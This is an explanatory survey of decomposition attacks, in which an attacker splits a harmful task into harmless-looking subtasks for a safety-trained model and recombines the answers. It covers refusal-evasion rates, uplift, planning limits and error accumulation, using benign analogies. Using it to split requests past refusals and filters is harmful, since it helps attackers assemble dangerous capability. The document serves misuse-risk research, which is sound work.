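# Whether attackers can recombine AI answers to harmless-looking subtasks into real harmful capability

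## What a decomposition attack is and what would count as success

A decomposition attack is a way to get harmful help from an AI model without sending it a request that looks harmful. The attacker splits a harmful task into subtasks that look innocent on their own and sends them to the model separately. Each answer is a fragment, and the attacker combines the fragments into a finished plan, program or product outside the model's view. This last step is recomposition. Researchers have described the method since 2023 and have shown repeatedly that models answer many subtasks of tasks they refuse. There is less evidence on whether the recombined result works, and on whether the attacker could have produced it without the model.

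### Why refusals depend on what is in view

Developers train large language models to decline requests for help with serious harm. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), one of the documents used in such training, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models. Many services also use filters, which are separate programs that screen requests and answers. Both safeguards work on the text available to them, usually the current conversation. If the purpose of a request appears only in another conversation or in the attacker's notes, that text contains little for either safeguard to detect.

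*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) formally defines a filter as a function that returns a string unchanged if it belongs to a set of permissible strings and otherwise returns a substitute, such as a refusal. Such a function can guarantee that each string it lets through is permissible, but it guarantees nothing about what someone builds from several of them, because it checks each one without the others or the plan for combining them.

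In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave 253 harmful tasks to seven agents (models that operate software tools by themselves) in a test environment of databases, code repositories and messaging services. Each agent received every task whole, and then in pieces, with the conversation history wiped between pieces. Six of the seven refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks but only 5.5% to 17% of the split ones, even though a split task counted as refused if the agent declined any one of its subtasks.

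### Split, answer, recombine

Suppose Maria wants to throw a surprise party for Tomas, but everyone who could help is a friend of his who would feel obliged to tell him. She asks one friend which restaurants have a private room, another which evening next week is quiet at the office, and a third how to bake a cake for thirty. None of them objects, because she never mentions a party. Maria then uses their answers to work out a plan on her own.

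Maria is the orchestrator, who has the full goal, splits the task and recombines the answers. Her friends play the role of the consultant, which in an attack is a strong, safety-trained model that receives only subtasks. The orchestrator can be a person, but in most experiments it is a weaker model that the attacker runs locally. This is typically an open-weight model, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and modify it.

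*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) represents the three stages as functions. A decomposer $D$ turns the task $X$ into subtasks, $\{X_1,\dots,X_n\} = D(X)$. The target model $T$ answers each one, $Y_i = T(X_i)$. A composer $C$ produces the final answer, $Y = C(\{Y_1,\dots,Y_n\})$. In the paper's main setup, the same weak model serves as both $D$ and $C$, and the strong model serves only as $T$. The weak model therefore performs every step that requires a grasp of the whole task, and much of the dispute over these attacks is about how serious a handicap that is.

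The attacker doesn't have to choose all the subtasks at the outset. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) run the attack in rounds. The orchestrator extracts the relevant part of each reply, adds it to what it has already collected, and uses the whole collection to write the next batch of questions. Similarly, if Maria learns that the private room holds only twenty people, she can ask about larger ones.

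In a decomposition attack, every output may be acceptable on its own, and any harm comes from what the attacker can infer or build from the outputs together. An ordinary jailbreak, by contrast, is an attempt to make the model produce a forbidden output, and it succeeds if that output appears.

### Where the idea came from

In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues called the technique "mosaic prompts". In a footnote, they cite a precedent from Isaac Asimov, who described a loophole in his own Three Laws of Robotics in which several robots each perform a step that seems innocent to them, but the steps together poison a human.

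Two papers from 2024 turned the argument into experiments. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, which first circulated that year, gave decomposition attacks their name and proposed to measure what the attacker learns from permitted answers. The test uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Let $p_0$ be the probability that the attacking model gives to the correct answer before the attack, and $p_1$ the probability afterwards. The leakage is

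$$p_1 \log \frac{p_1}{p_0}.$$

A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and a rise from 0.001 to 0.009 are both ninefold, so without the factor in front of the logarithm they would score the same, even though an attacker at 0.009 still has almost no idea of the answer. With the factor, the first rise scores a hundred times higher.

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) instead asked what an attacker could produce by combining several models. The attacker queries the models in sequence and succeeds by obtaining an output with a specified malicious property, such as a program that does a certain kind of damage. The attacker has access to a capable model that refuses harmful requests and a less capable one that complies. Testing either model alone can miss what the pair can do, and they concluded that even a perfectly aligned frontier model could contribute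 to harm without ever producing a malicious output.

### Uplift

A success rate for the attack does not settle how much the consultant contributed. For that one needs uplift, the gain in an attacker's success over what the same attacker achieves without the model in question. For a set of tasks $T$, Brown and colleagues define it as

$$\Delta(T) = r_{\text{attack}}(T) - r_{\text{weak}}(T),$$

where $r_{\text{attack}}$ is the share of tasks completed with the strong model's help and $r_{\text{weak}}$ the share the weak model completes when asked directly. If Maria would bring off seven parties in ten on her own and manages nine in ten with her friends' answers, the uplift is 0.2.

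Subtracting what a model scores by itself can remove the whole effect. In one of the pairings Brown and colleagues tested, the open-weight model Qwen3-235B answered 73% of their hazardous biology questions correctly by itself and 73% with fragments from GPT-5, so the uplift was zero despite the high success rate. A baseline that is too low can also overstate the uplift. Some of their weak models scored low alone partly because they refused, and an attacker who had removed those refusals would have started from a higher score and gained less.

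Jones and colleagues reach the same requirement by a different argument. An attacker who can already write the malicious output could have any model copy it and count that as misuse, so the result is meaningful only if the attacker is limited in some way. The limits must also be the same for the attack and the unaided baseline. Kothamasu and colleagues used GPT-4o, a fairly capable model, to split their tasks, but their unaided baseline was a small Llama model with its refusals removed, which complied with every whole task and completed none. Their experiment is good evidence that splitting defeats refusals, but much weaker evidence about what a poorly equipped attacker gains, because GPT-4o did the planning.

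An answered subtask is not yet uplift, because the attacker may have known the answer already or been able to find it in a textbook. In an extreme case from Glukhov and colleagues, a model that will print single letters has in a sense supplied the raw material for any forbidden text, but only someone who already knows the text can put the letters in order. A fragment can also be correct but useless because it rests on assumptions that the other fragments contradict.

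A recombined answer can also read well without working. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) had one fixed model split each of 600 harmful goals into five questions and recombine the replies. They varied only the consultant, the model that answered the questions. A panel of language models then judged which of two recombined answers gave more practical help, and within two model families, larger consultants tended to win. But this only ranks consultants against one another, and the paper says that experts would have to review the outputs before the scores could support claims about real-world capability. Brown and colleagues use an objective outcome, the right option on a multiple-choice question, but nobody has to carry out the answer. They suggest that a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect stand-in for a human non-expert, though only experiments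 with people can show how imperfect it is.

### The two positions

Sceptics hold that there is a recomposition bottleneck, meaning that splitting a task and recombining the answers is hard enough to keep most attackers from getting a working result. Listing the right subtasks requires knowing what the task consists of, and a person who lacks that knowledge will not notice an omission. If Maria has never organised anything, she may not think to ask when the restaurant closes. Combining the answers is also difficult because each friend answered without hearing the others. The cake recipe may require an oven that the venue does not have, and only Maria is in a position to notice. Even the 2023 paper that introduced mosaic prompts concedes that the attacker must know both how the pieces fit together and which requests will yield them, and that this can be a strong assumption. Brown and colleagues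 also observe that when a strong model is willing to answer a question directly, routing it through subtasks lowers accuracy.

Jones and colleagues take the opposing position. They argue that many harmful tasks combine hard but benign parts with easy but malicious ones, so an attacker can get help with the hard parts and do the rest alone. If Maria is planning a surprise party for Tomas, she can ask anyone how to cook for thirty people, and she needs no help writing the "Surprise, Tomas" banner that would give the secret away. Models can also automate the assembly. In some of the experiments, a weak model came up with harmless problems related to the original task, passed them to a strong model, and used the solutions as worked examples for that task. The pairs often did better than either model alone. An attacker who doesn't know the task's structure might also be able to learn it from a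 consultant.

Liao and colleagues offer a theorem that bears on this second position. Let $R$ be the probability that recombining $k$ fragments from a deployed model gives a forbidden result, and $R^*$ the same probability when the fragments come from an ideal model that has learnt the distribution of its training data perfectly. If all subtasks come from the same distribution, then

$$|R - R^*| \le \sqrt{k\Delta_n/2},$$

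where $\Delta_n$ is the deployed model's excess loss, a measure of how far its answers are, on average, from the ideal model's. As models improve, $\Delta_n$ shrinks and $R$ must lie closer to $R^*$. If the training data contain the scattered ingredients of something dangerous, better models can therefore make it easier to recover.

The bound is loose. With five subtasks, an excess loss of 0.4 nats (the natural-logarithm unit of information) over an entire answer makes the right-hand side equal to 1, which any two probabilities satisfy. More importantly, the theorem holds the method of recombination fixed. If that method cannot make a working result even from ideal answers, $R^*$ is close to zero and better answers change little. The theorem therefore addresses the quality of the answers, while sceptics mostly doubt the stages before and after the subtasks are answered.

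The two camps can thus agree on nearly every refusal statistic and still disagree about the danger. They disagree about whether the scarce expertise lies in answering the subtasks or in knowing which subtasks are needed and how to combine the answers. There is no reason to expect this to be the same for a phishing campaign and a chemical weapon.

### Where the attack can fail

In a decomposition attack, the attacker must split the task into subtasks, get them answered, assemble the answers and carry out the result. All four stages must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chance at each stage, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If that chance is 80% at every stage, the attack has about a 41% chance of succeeding. An attacker who can recognise a failure and try again will do better, so success depends heavily on the attacker's ability to check their own work.

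Splitting fails when the list of subtasks has a gap, or when one of them still gives the purpose away.

The answering step fails when the consultant refuses or makes a mistake, and published failure rates vary considerably. Across the eight consultants that Liao and colleagues tested, about 3% of replies were outright refusals and another 7% were partial refusals. Brown and colleagues chose biology questions because safety-trained models refuse them, and found that GPT-5 answered only 48% of the subtasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 42%. The rates most likely differ because some tasks remain recognisably hazardous even when split into subtasks.

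Assembly fails when the fragments do not fit together, or when the orchestrator cannot tell which fragments are faulty. For example, Maria may end up with a booking for twenty people and a cake for thirty, and be unable to tell which number is wrong.

An attacker who has a correct plan still has to carry it out. In experiments by Kothamasu and colleagues, refusals accounted for between 3% and 32% of the split tasks that fell short of full success, depending on the agent. In the rest, the agent tried to do the work but could not complete it. Those agents were acting on software, where each subtask changed the environment directly and left its result in place for the next. When the product is a physical object, a person has to make it, and some of the skill required is tacit knowledge, which comes from practice and is hard to convey in writing.

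## Why splitting a task well takes knowledge of the task

To split a task usefully, an attacker must list every step it needs, word each subtask precisely enough for an AI that cannot see the rest, and specify how the answers will fit together, all before asking the first question. Sceptics argue that this takes knowledge of the whole task. If they are right, an attacker without that knowledge will get answers that are correct but don't accomplish the intended task.

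The argument depends much on what "knowledge of the whole" means, because a person can know that a house needs foundations, wiring and a roof without being able to wire it. It also assumes that the attacker must list all the subtasks before starting work and has no help in writing the list. Researchers have tested most of these assumptions on ordinary tasks, usually without considering attacks.

### Splitting work among people who cannot see the whole

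As part of its work on safe AI, the research organisation Ought ran a project called *Factored Cognition*, which explored whether people who mostly lack the context can solve a hard problem through many small contributions. In one experiment in late 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay on mathematical programming puzzles. Each had ten minutes before handing over notes and code to the next. Goldhaber and Evans report in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020) that the volunteers started 40 problems, each of which would have taken one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone, and solved four.

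One participant recalled making the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which took no understanding of the wider problem. At other times the participant found a ten-page document with no clear next step. Somebody still had to understand the problem well enough to define a good subtask. The experiment is weak evidence of how hard that is. Most players had no practice at working this way, 15 of the 40 problems had chains of five people or fewer, and Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with solo work. Players also had at most ten minutes at a stretch, while an attacker can spend weeks on a plan.

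Language models later made cleaner experiments possible. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave 1,200 multiple-choice questions to a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3. It got 86.0% right when it reasoned step by step, and 85.6% when it wrote and answered subquestions in one continuous text. When each subquestion went to a fresh context without the original question, as in a decomposition attack, accuracy fell to 81.8%, still above the 79.7% it scored when it saw some examples and answered directly.

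Isolation therefore lowered the score by about four points, on questions as simple as whether one band formed before another. The model sometimes wrote a subquestion that made no sense without the original question, got no answer, and then repeated it, even though the researchers had refined their examples by hand to prevent this. Subquestions do need precise wording, but this is a modest handicap when the original question is short and has an obvious structure.

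### The steps that planners leave out

Longer tasks are harder to split correctly. *LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in a toy world of rooms, doors, keys and balls. Each model received the full map and all the rules as text, and had to split a mission into subgoals. A hand-coded bot then carried out the subgoals without being told the mission. When the bot could add its own steps as it met obstacles, between 76% and 89% of the splits succeeded, depending on the model. When it had to follow the list as written, only 36% to 72% did. On missions that needed ten or more subgoals, no model produced a list that worked as written.

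The models usually put the steps in a workable order but left out the routine work in between, such as opening a door or moving an object that blocked the path. On a mission that involved a red door, GPT-5.4 listed that door and omitted the others on the route. The strict score is somewhat harsh because it also penalises models for skipping steps that only this bot's conventions require. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, so more reasoning might have helped.

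This result supports the sceptics' conclusion but not quite their reasoning. The models had the complete map and rules, but they still omitted steps because they failed to foresee what the plan would run into. A competent bot carrying out the plan could repair most of the damage. In a decomposition attack, the consultant can repair gaps within its own subtask, but only the orchestrator can fill gaps between subtasks, because the consultant cannot see them.

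Other experiments measure how much a poor planner lowers the whole system's performance. *PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) paired different models as planner and executor, the model that carries out the steps. The system scored only about 30% with Gemini 2.0 Flash as planner, even when the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash was the executor. It reached about 50% with Gemini 2.5 Pro planning and Gemini 2.0 Flash executing.

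*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) kept the same pool of worker models and changed only the orchestrator, which could not use tools or answer anything itself. Averaged over eight kinds of task, the score was 50.5 with GPT-5.4 as orchestrator. With Qwen3-30B, a small open-weight model, it was 25.2, barely above the 24.4 that the best worker scored alone. However, these workers were small or inexpensive models, while the model an attacker consults would usually be stronger than the orchestrator.

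### Knowing the outline and doing the hard part

The most direct reply to the expertise argument is that a planner needs only the outline of a task. In *Divide-or-Conquer?*, Wu, Bai and colleagues (2024) give the example of asking whether Messi or Ronaldo is older. A reader can split this into two questions about the players' ages and a comparison without knowing the facts needed to answer it. They suspected that a small model would learn to split questions more easily than to solve them, and tested this by using GPT-3.5 to teach the much smaller Vicuna-13B.

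On a reading-comprehension test, GPT-3.5 scored 55.7 when it both wrote and answered the subquestions. The score dropped to 47.1 when Vicuna wrote them instead. In one case, when the question was how many field goals two teams had kicked in the first half, Vicuna asked which teams had played and who was ahead at the end. After training on GPT-3.5's splits, Vicuna wrote subquestions that brought the score back to 55.2. When Vicuna was instead trained to answer subquestions written by GPT-3.5, the score was only 13.4. Wu and colleagues suggest that skill at splitting is hard to acquire from scratch but easy to pass on, because it depends more on logic than on stored knowledge.

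If that holds generally, the sceptics are wrong about which step needs the scarce expertise. But the instructions allowed at most three subquestions, and the splitter could see from the accompanying passage what the question was about. A long project in an unfamiliar field has more than three parts and comes with no such passage.

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, show how much the answer varies with the kind of work. They tried a weak and a strong model in each role. Let $a_{SW}$ be the accuracy with a strong planner and a weak executor, and so on for the other pairings. The value of a better planner is then its average benefit across the two executors:

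$$\phi_P = \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SW} - a_{WW}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(a_{SS} - a_{WS}).$$

On questions about financial documents, two weak models scored 28.7%, a strong planner with a weak executor 20.0%, a weak planner with a strong executor 60.0%, and two strong models 57.3%. On average, the better planner lowered the score by 5.7 points and the better executor raised it by 34.3. A decomposition attack relies on a weak planner with a strong executor, and here that pairing did no worse than two strong models. On queries to a medical records system, where success depends mainly on choosing the right request, the better planner raised the score by 29 points and the better executor by 3. Repairing software also depended on the planner when the models were small. In all of these tests, the executor saw the whole plan and could make up for some of its faults, which a model consulted on a single subtask cannot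 do.

How well a model orchestrates depends on more than its size. *ToolOrchestra* (2025) describes a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to direct other models and tools. It scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, against 35.1% for GPT-5. The much larger Qwen3-30B added almost nothing as an orchestrator in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The benchmarks differ, but training for the role probably explains part of the contrast.

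### Splitting in advance and splitting along the way

The orchestrator can also write its subtasks in rounds, as in the attack that Glukhov and colleagues built. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes proactive decomposition, which produces a complete plan before any action, from progressive decomposition, which extends or revises the plan as results come in.

Suppose Maria, who has never programmed, wants a small database application to track who has borrowed which tool from a neighbourhood shed. If she divides the work in advance, she might ask for a table of tools, a table of members, a form for recording loans and a page listing overdue tools. Each piece works by itself, but the form identifies members by name while the table uses numbers. Maria also never thought to ask for a way to record returns, so every borrowed tool eventually appears on the overdue page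 and stays there even after it has been returned.

If she splits the task as she goes, she asks for the two tables, tries them, and then asks for the form. When the form rejects a name, she describes the error and learns that both parts need the same identifier. When the first drill comes back, she finds nowhere to record it and asks for a way to record it. She could not have listed these steps at the outset, but she only had to notice each problem and describe it.

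Some faults give no such signal. If two volunteers save a loan at the same moment, one record may silently overwrite the other. If Maria has never heard of backups, she won't find out that she needs them until the laptop fails.

Experiments mostly favour working step by step. In *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan et al., 2025), letting a planner revise its plan during web tasks raised success by 10.31 percentage points, to 53.94%. In *DynaHarness* (2026), robot agents that chose one step at a time succeeded in 74.00% of 800 trials, against 63.75% for agents that had to commit to a full sequence, although the stepwise agents could also substitute actions and insert recovery steps. *ADaPT* (2023) split a task further only when the executor got stuck, and beat its baselines by up to 33 points.

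The advantage is smaller when the steps barely depend on one another. Wu and colleagues saw no gain from interactive splitting on mathematics and reading questions. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) covers 158 web tasks that agents had never completed without a plan. It reports that some form of planning succeeded at least once on 45 of them, and that fixed plans gave the more consistent results.

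Splitting a task one step at a time still takes some knowledge, but more of the current step than of the whole task. The bot that Malek and colleagues used for checking starts with a single subgoal, such as picking up a ball. It heads for the ball until it meets a locked door, then looks for the key. It solves every mission this way, but its programmers had to build in what to do about locked doors. Knowing what to ask also matters. In *Grounded in Imagination* (2026), an agent that could not choose its questions well needed 52.7 rounds instead of 44.1 in environments that changed as it acted. A difference like that would slow a patient attacker more than stop one.

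The larger limit is the lack of feedback. Maria can run her application after every change and see any errors. Someone asking about a process they cannot try out can adapt each question to the previous reply, but has no such test of whether the answers work. Asking step by step also tends to reveal more of the project, because Maria has to describe what she has built so far, and this gives the consultant more from which to infer the goal.

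### Recognising a good plan

Another reply is that an attacker who cannot write a good plan may still be able to recognize one. An orchestrator could then generate several splits and keep the best. Malek and colleagues found some support for this. The models they tested were much better at predicting where a series of moves would lead than at finding a series that led to a goal. Kimi-K2.5 predicted the end point correctly for 93% of sequences of 26 or more actions, but found a valid route for only 36% of the goals that needed more than 30 actions. The model had been told every rule of the world it was planning in, however, and a novice in an unfamiliar field has no such rules to check a plan against.

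When the checker has to rely on judgement, the advantage largely disappears. Jiang and colleagues added a model that reviewed each plan before it was carried out. When GPT-5.4 reviewed plans by GLM-5.1, a weaker planner on those tasks, success rose from 69.9% to 83.8%. When GLM-5.1 reviewed GPT-5.4's plans, success fell from 80.4% to 75.3%. They conclude that a reviewer is worth adding only if it is a better planner than the model it reviews. Plans that read well also don't reliably work. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found a correlation of at most 0.18 between a plan's judged quality and success on the task.

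Missing steps are especially hard to spot. Ought (2020), in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, had experts read a film review, make a true or false claim about it, and back the claim with a small tree of subclaims and quotations. Other people each judged one step of the tree without seeing the review. Under one way of pooling their judgements, they accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked that a key piece of evidence was missing. Unlike these judges, an attacker can read the whole plan, but still has to notice which steps are missing.

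### Which attackers the argument constrains

The argument applies most strongly to a novice who has no capable planner and whose goal takes many interdependent steps that they cannot test along the way. Such a person may not manage to ask a useful question. In some human trials, novices failed to get correct advice from models that could have given it.

The need to know the task hardly constrains a specialist who is missing one skill. An event planner who cannot bake still knows what to ask the baker, when the cake has to arrive and how many people it must feed. It also doesn't stop a group that can recruit such a specialist, and recorded cases show that criminals differ widely in skill. Tasks also demand less of the orchestrator when their outline is well known, or when failures are easy to see and use up few resources.

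It is less clear whether the need for expertise would stop a novice who has a good planning model. The planner has to be given the whole goal, so a safety-trained model that recognises the goal will probably refuse. The novice therefore needs a model that will accept the task, typically an open-weight one with its refusals removed, and the protection depends on how well the best such model plans in the field concerned. Experiments that pair a weak model with a strong one have found that better splitting makes the attack more successful.

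## How lost context and accumulated errors spoil an assembled answer

Even if the list of subtasks is complete and the consultant answers every one, the assembled answer can still fail. An individual answer may be wrong, or it may be right in general but wrong for the hidden task, which the consultant knew nothing about. The answers may also each be right but not fit together.

Suppose Maria is cooking dinner for forty people at a mountain hut and asks several friends for recipes without saying where the dinner is. One of them mistypes the amount of salt in the soup. Another gives her a boiling time for dried beans that is correct at sea level, but water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains, so the beans stay hard. Two others send excellent instructions for a roast and for bread, but both dishes need the hut's only oven at six o'clock.

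Maria can tell that the amount of salt is wrong by tasting the soup, and a second friend would probably give her the right amount. Asking ten friends about the beans won't help unless she mentions the altitude, because they will all assume an ordinary kitchen. Only Maria can notice the conflict over the oven. An attacker faces the same problems, and supplying the missing context may also reveal the attacker's purpose.

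### How errors multiply

The simplest model of wrong fragments treats a task as $n$ steps, all of them necessary, each of which succeeds with probability $p$ independently of the rest. The whole then succeeds with probability

$$p^n.$$

Suppose a plan works only if every step is correct, and errors at different steps are independent. A 20-step plan with a 95% chance of being correct at each step then has about a 36% chance of working. With an 80% chance at each step, it has about a 1% chance. If these assumptions hold, a long plan assembled from fairly good answers will usually fail.

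The result is very different if the attacker notices every error and can attempt each step up to $k$ times. A step then fails only if all $k$ attempts fail, so the whole succeeds with probability

$$\left(1-(1-p)^k\right)^n.$$

With $p = 0.8$, $k = 3$ and $n = 20$, the attacker's chance is about 85%, up from 1%, even though the consultant is no more accurate than before.

Most of this gain comes from checking each step separately. An attacker who can test only the finished product has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts at the whole task. Getting one success takes 87 complete attempts on average, or more than 1,700 single steps. With a check after every step and no limit on retries, the average is 25 steps.

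The gain also shrinks quickly if some errors go unnoticed. Let $d$ be the share of wrong answers that the attacker recognises as wrong, and assume that the attacker never rejects a right one. Each step then ends with a right answer with probability

$$\frac{p\left[1-\left((1-p)d\right)^k\right]}{1-(1-p)d}.$$

If the attacker notices every error, $d = 1$ and the result is the same as before. If the attacker notices half of them, the chance of completing all 20 steps drops from 0.85 to about 0.09. Unlimited retries barely raise that chance, because the attacker has no reason to retry a wrong answer that looks right.

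Retrying also helps little if each failure uses up a month or scarce materials, since the attacker won't get many attempts. The attempts must also be independent. If a model is always right on 80% of steps and always wrong on the other 20%, its average accuracy is 80%, but asking again brings the same answer. The chance of completing 20 steps therefore stays at about 1% however often the attacker asks. A model that has learnt a common misconception will likewise be wrong every time it is asked a question that the misconception affects.

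However, dependence between steps can help the attacker. If a model with 95% accuracy per step makes all its errors on one task in twenty, it completes 95% of its tasks, rather than the 36% expected if errors were independent. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot experiment with agents that work out value-added tax, allows that accuracy on the whole task may exceed the product of the per-step accuracies when errors cluster on the same hard cases. Accuracy may also fall below that product when handoffs between agents introduce new errors.

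### Whether long tasks fail at a steady rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, compared the multiplication model's prediction for long tasks with data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR had run agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning, and measured each task's length by how long it took a human. Ord found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human time fitted the results about as well as METR's own curve, which has one more adjustable number. On this model, doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour ones.

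If equal parts of a task have the same independent chance of failure, splitting the task doesn't by itself change the overall chance of success. When a task with a 50% chance of success is split into 20 equal parts, each part has about a 96.6% chance, and the chance that all 20 succeed is still 50%. The attacker improves the odds only by checking the result of each part and retrying those that fail.

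The fit was rough. A constant rate implies that the task length an agent can handle with 80% reliability is about a third of the length it can handle with 50% reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data, the two lengths were 15 and 59 minutes, which is closer to a quarter. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve,

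$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^{\kappa}},$$

where $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$ and $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $\kappa = 1$ and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is smaller. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With $\kappa = 0.6$, an agent that completes half the tasks of one length completes about 35% of those twice as long, where a constant rate would give 25%.

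*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the data don't justify concluding that an agent which survives the early steps has understood the task and will probably finish. Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, produces the same kind of curve as a failure rate that falls during every task. Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Under Zhao's assumptions, a fitted value of 0.6 means only that the true value within a task is at least 0.6, so the failure rate could even be rising.

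Zhao also tested directly whether a step gets harder when it belongs to a longer task. In four preregistered experiments, two open-weight reasoning models worked through the same opening steps, once as the whole task and once as the first half of a task twice as long. The models were less accurate on the shared steps in the longer task every time. The largest part of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists the models had to read for the longer task.

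The task was synthetic and both models were open-weight, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. But its direction favours the attacker, because a consultant that sees one short subtask has less material to handle than a model working through the entire project, and may therefore do that step more accurately.

### Voting in place of checking

An attacker who can't recognise a right answer may still be able to ask several times and take the most common one. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied this idea to the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle whose shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

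They made a separate model call for every move and repeated it until one answer was $k$ votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability $p$ and competes with a single wrong one, it wins the vote with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

In the earlier example of 20 steps at 80% accuracy, requiring a lead of three votes at each step gives an overall chance of success of about 0.73. This is somewhat worse than three attempts with perfect error detection, but nobody has to be able to recognize a right answer.

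The method works even better when individual errors are rare. At one error per thousand moves, an uncorrected run of a million moves is practically certain to fail, while requiring a lead of three votes raises the chance of success to about 99.9%. The lead needed to maintain a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and inexpensive model, with a lead of three, and discarded any answer that was unusually long or badly formatted. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error.

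This is strong evidence that errors need not accumulate in a long chain. It is much weaker evidence about lost context, because every call received the overall strategy and the current position of the disks. Meyerson and colleagues also fixed the division into steps beforehand, and they tested carrying out a known strategy, which they distinguish from finding one. A move in this puzzle is also short enough for a program to check whether two answers match. Competent answers to an open-ended question rarely match word for word, so a person or a model has to judge whether they agree.

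Voting also requires the model's errors to vary from one attempt to the next. In a preliminary check, Meyerson and colleagues had the model attempt 10,000 sampled moves twice, and it got none of them wrong both times. On the full puzzle, a few moves had much higher error rates than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting to settle. Discarding the long and malformed answers reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

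*LEAD* (2026) tried the same voting scheme on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which a few steps are far harder for models than the rest. On those steps the model tended to repeat the same mistake, so the votes converged on a wrong answer and adding more votes didn't help. One such step is enough to ruin a solution that depends on every step.

*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for how much correlation costs. If any two votes have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ votes are worth only

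$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, a hundred votes are worth about three. However many votes one collects from a single model, accuracy can't rise above the share of questions on which the right answer is the model's most common one.

Some designs assume that errors in repeated calls are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) starts from this assumption on the grounds that each call uses a different random seed, and relaxes it only later. But a new seed changes only which answer the model draws, not what it has learnt. METR's data also suggest that repeated attempts tend to succeed or fail together. Zhao cites an analysis in which an agent's attempts at the same task all had the same outcome in 83% of cases, where independence would predict about 60%.

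### Answers that lack context

Voting and retrying can't repair an answer that is wrong because the question left something out. Every attempt starts from the same incomplete question, so the answers may agree and still be wrong for the task.

The largest experiment on incomplete questions concerns ordinary conversations. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and solving arithmetic problems, and broke each into pieces. One piece might be the question of how long it will take to make enough snowballs, another the number needed, and a third the fact that some melt. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers tested 15 models in more than 200,000 conversations.

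When models received an instruction one piece at a time, their scores fell by 39% on average compared with receiving the full instruction at the start. When they received all the pieces at once as a bulleted list, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the loss came from the piecemeal delivery, not the rewording. Splitting the instruction into just two pieces was enough to cause the loss. The models tended to guess at missing details, propose a full solution too early and then keep it when later pieces contradicted the guess.

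Reminders helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with full instructions and 59.1 when it received them piece by piece. The piecemeal score rose to 65.3 when every turn repeated all the earlier pieces, and to 76.6 when everything was instead restated once at the end. The wrong guesses were still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new one with all the requirements in a single message.

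Models also became much less consistent, with the gap between good and bad runs more than doubling. Scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only about 16%, so an attacker who can tell good runs from bad ones would see a smaller drop than average.

Later work suggests that part of the problem is correctable. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to models misreading what the user means, not to a lack of ability, and reports that rewriting the user's input recovers a substantial part of it. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to answer a piecemeal request as they would a complete one, and the models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-turn performance. The paper says that without such training, even frontier models do worse on piecemeal requests.

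A decomposition attack differs from these conversations in two ways, one that makes errors less likely and one that makes them more likely. If each subtask goes to a fresh conversation, the consultant has no earlier wrong guess to stick to. But the models in the experiments eventually received all the information, whereas a consultant may never receive the fact that makes its answer unsuitable. Training a model to handle piecemeal requests doesn't help if that fact is never provided.

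Radhakrishnan and colleagues measured a four-point loss when they isolated subquestions. That result is probably a guide mainly to short questions with an obvious structure. It is weak evidence about a long project, in which a single unstated condition can affect many of the answers.

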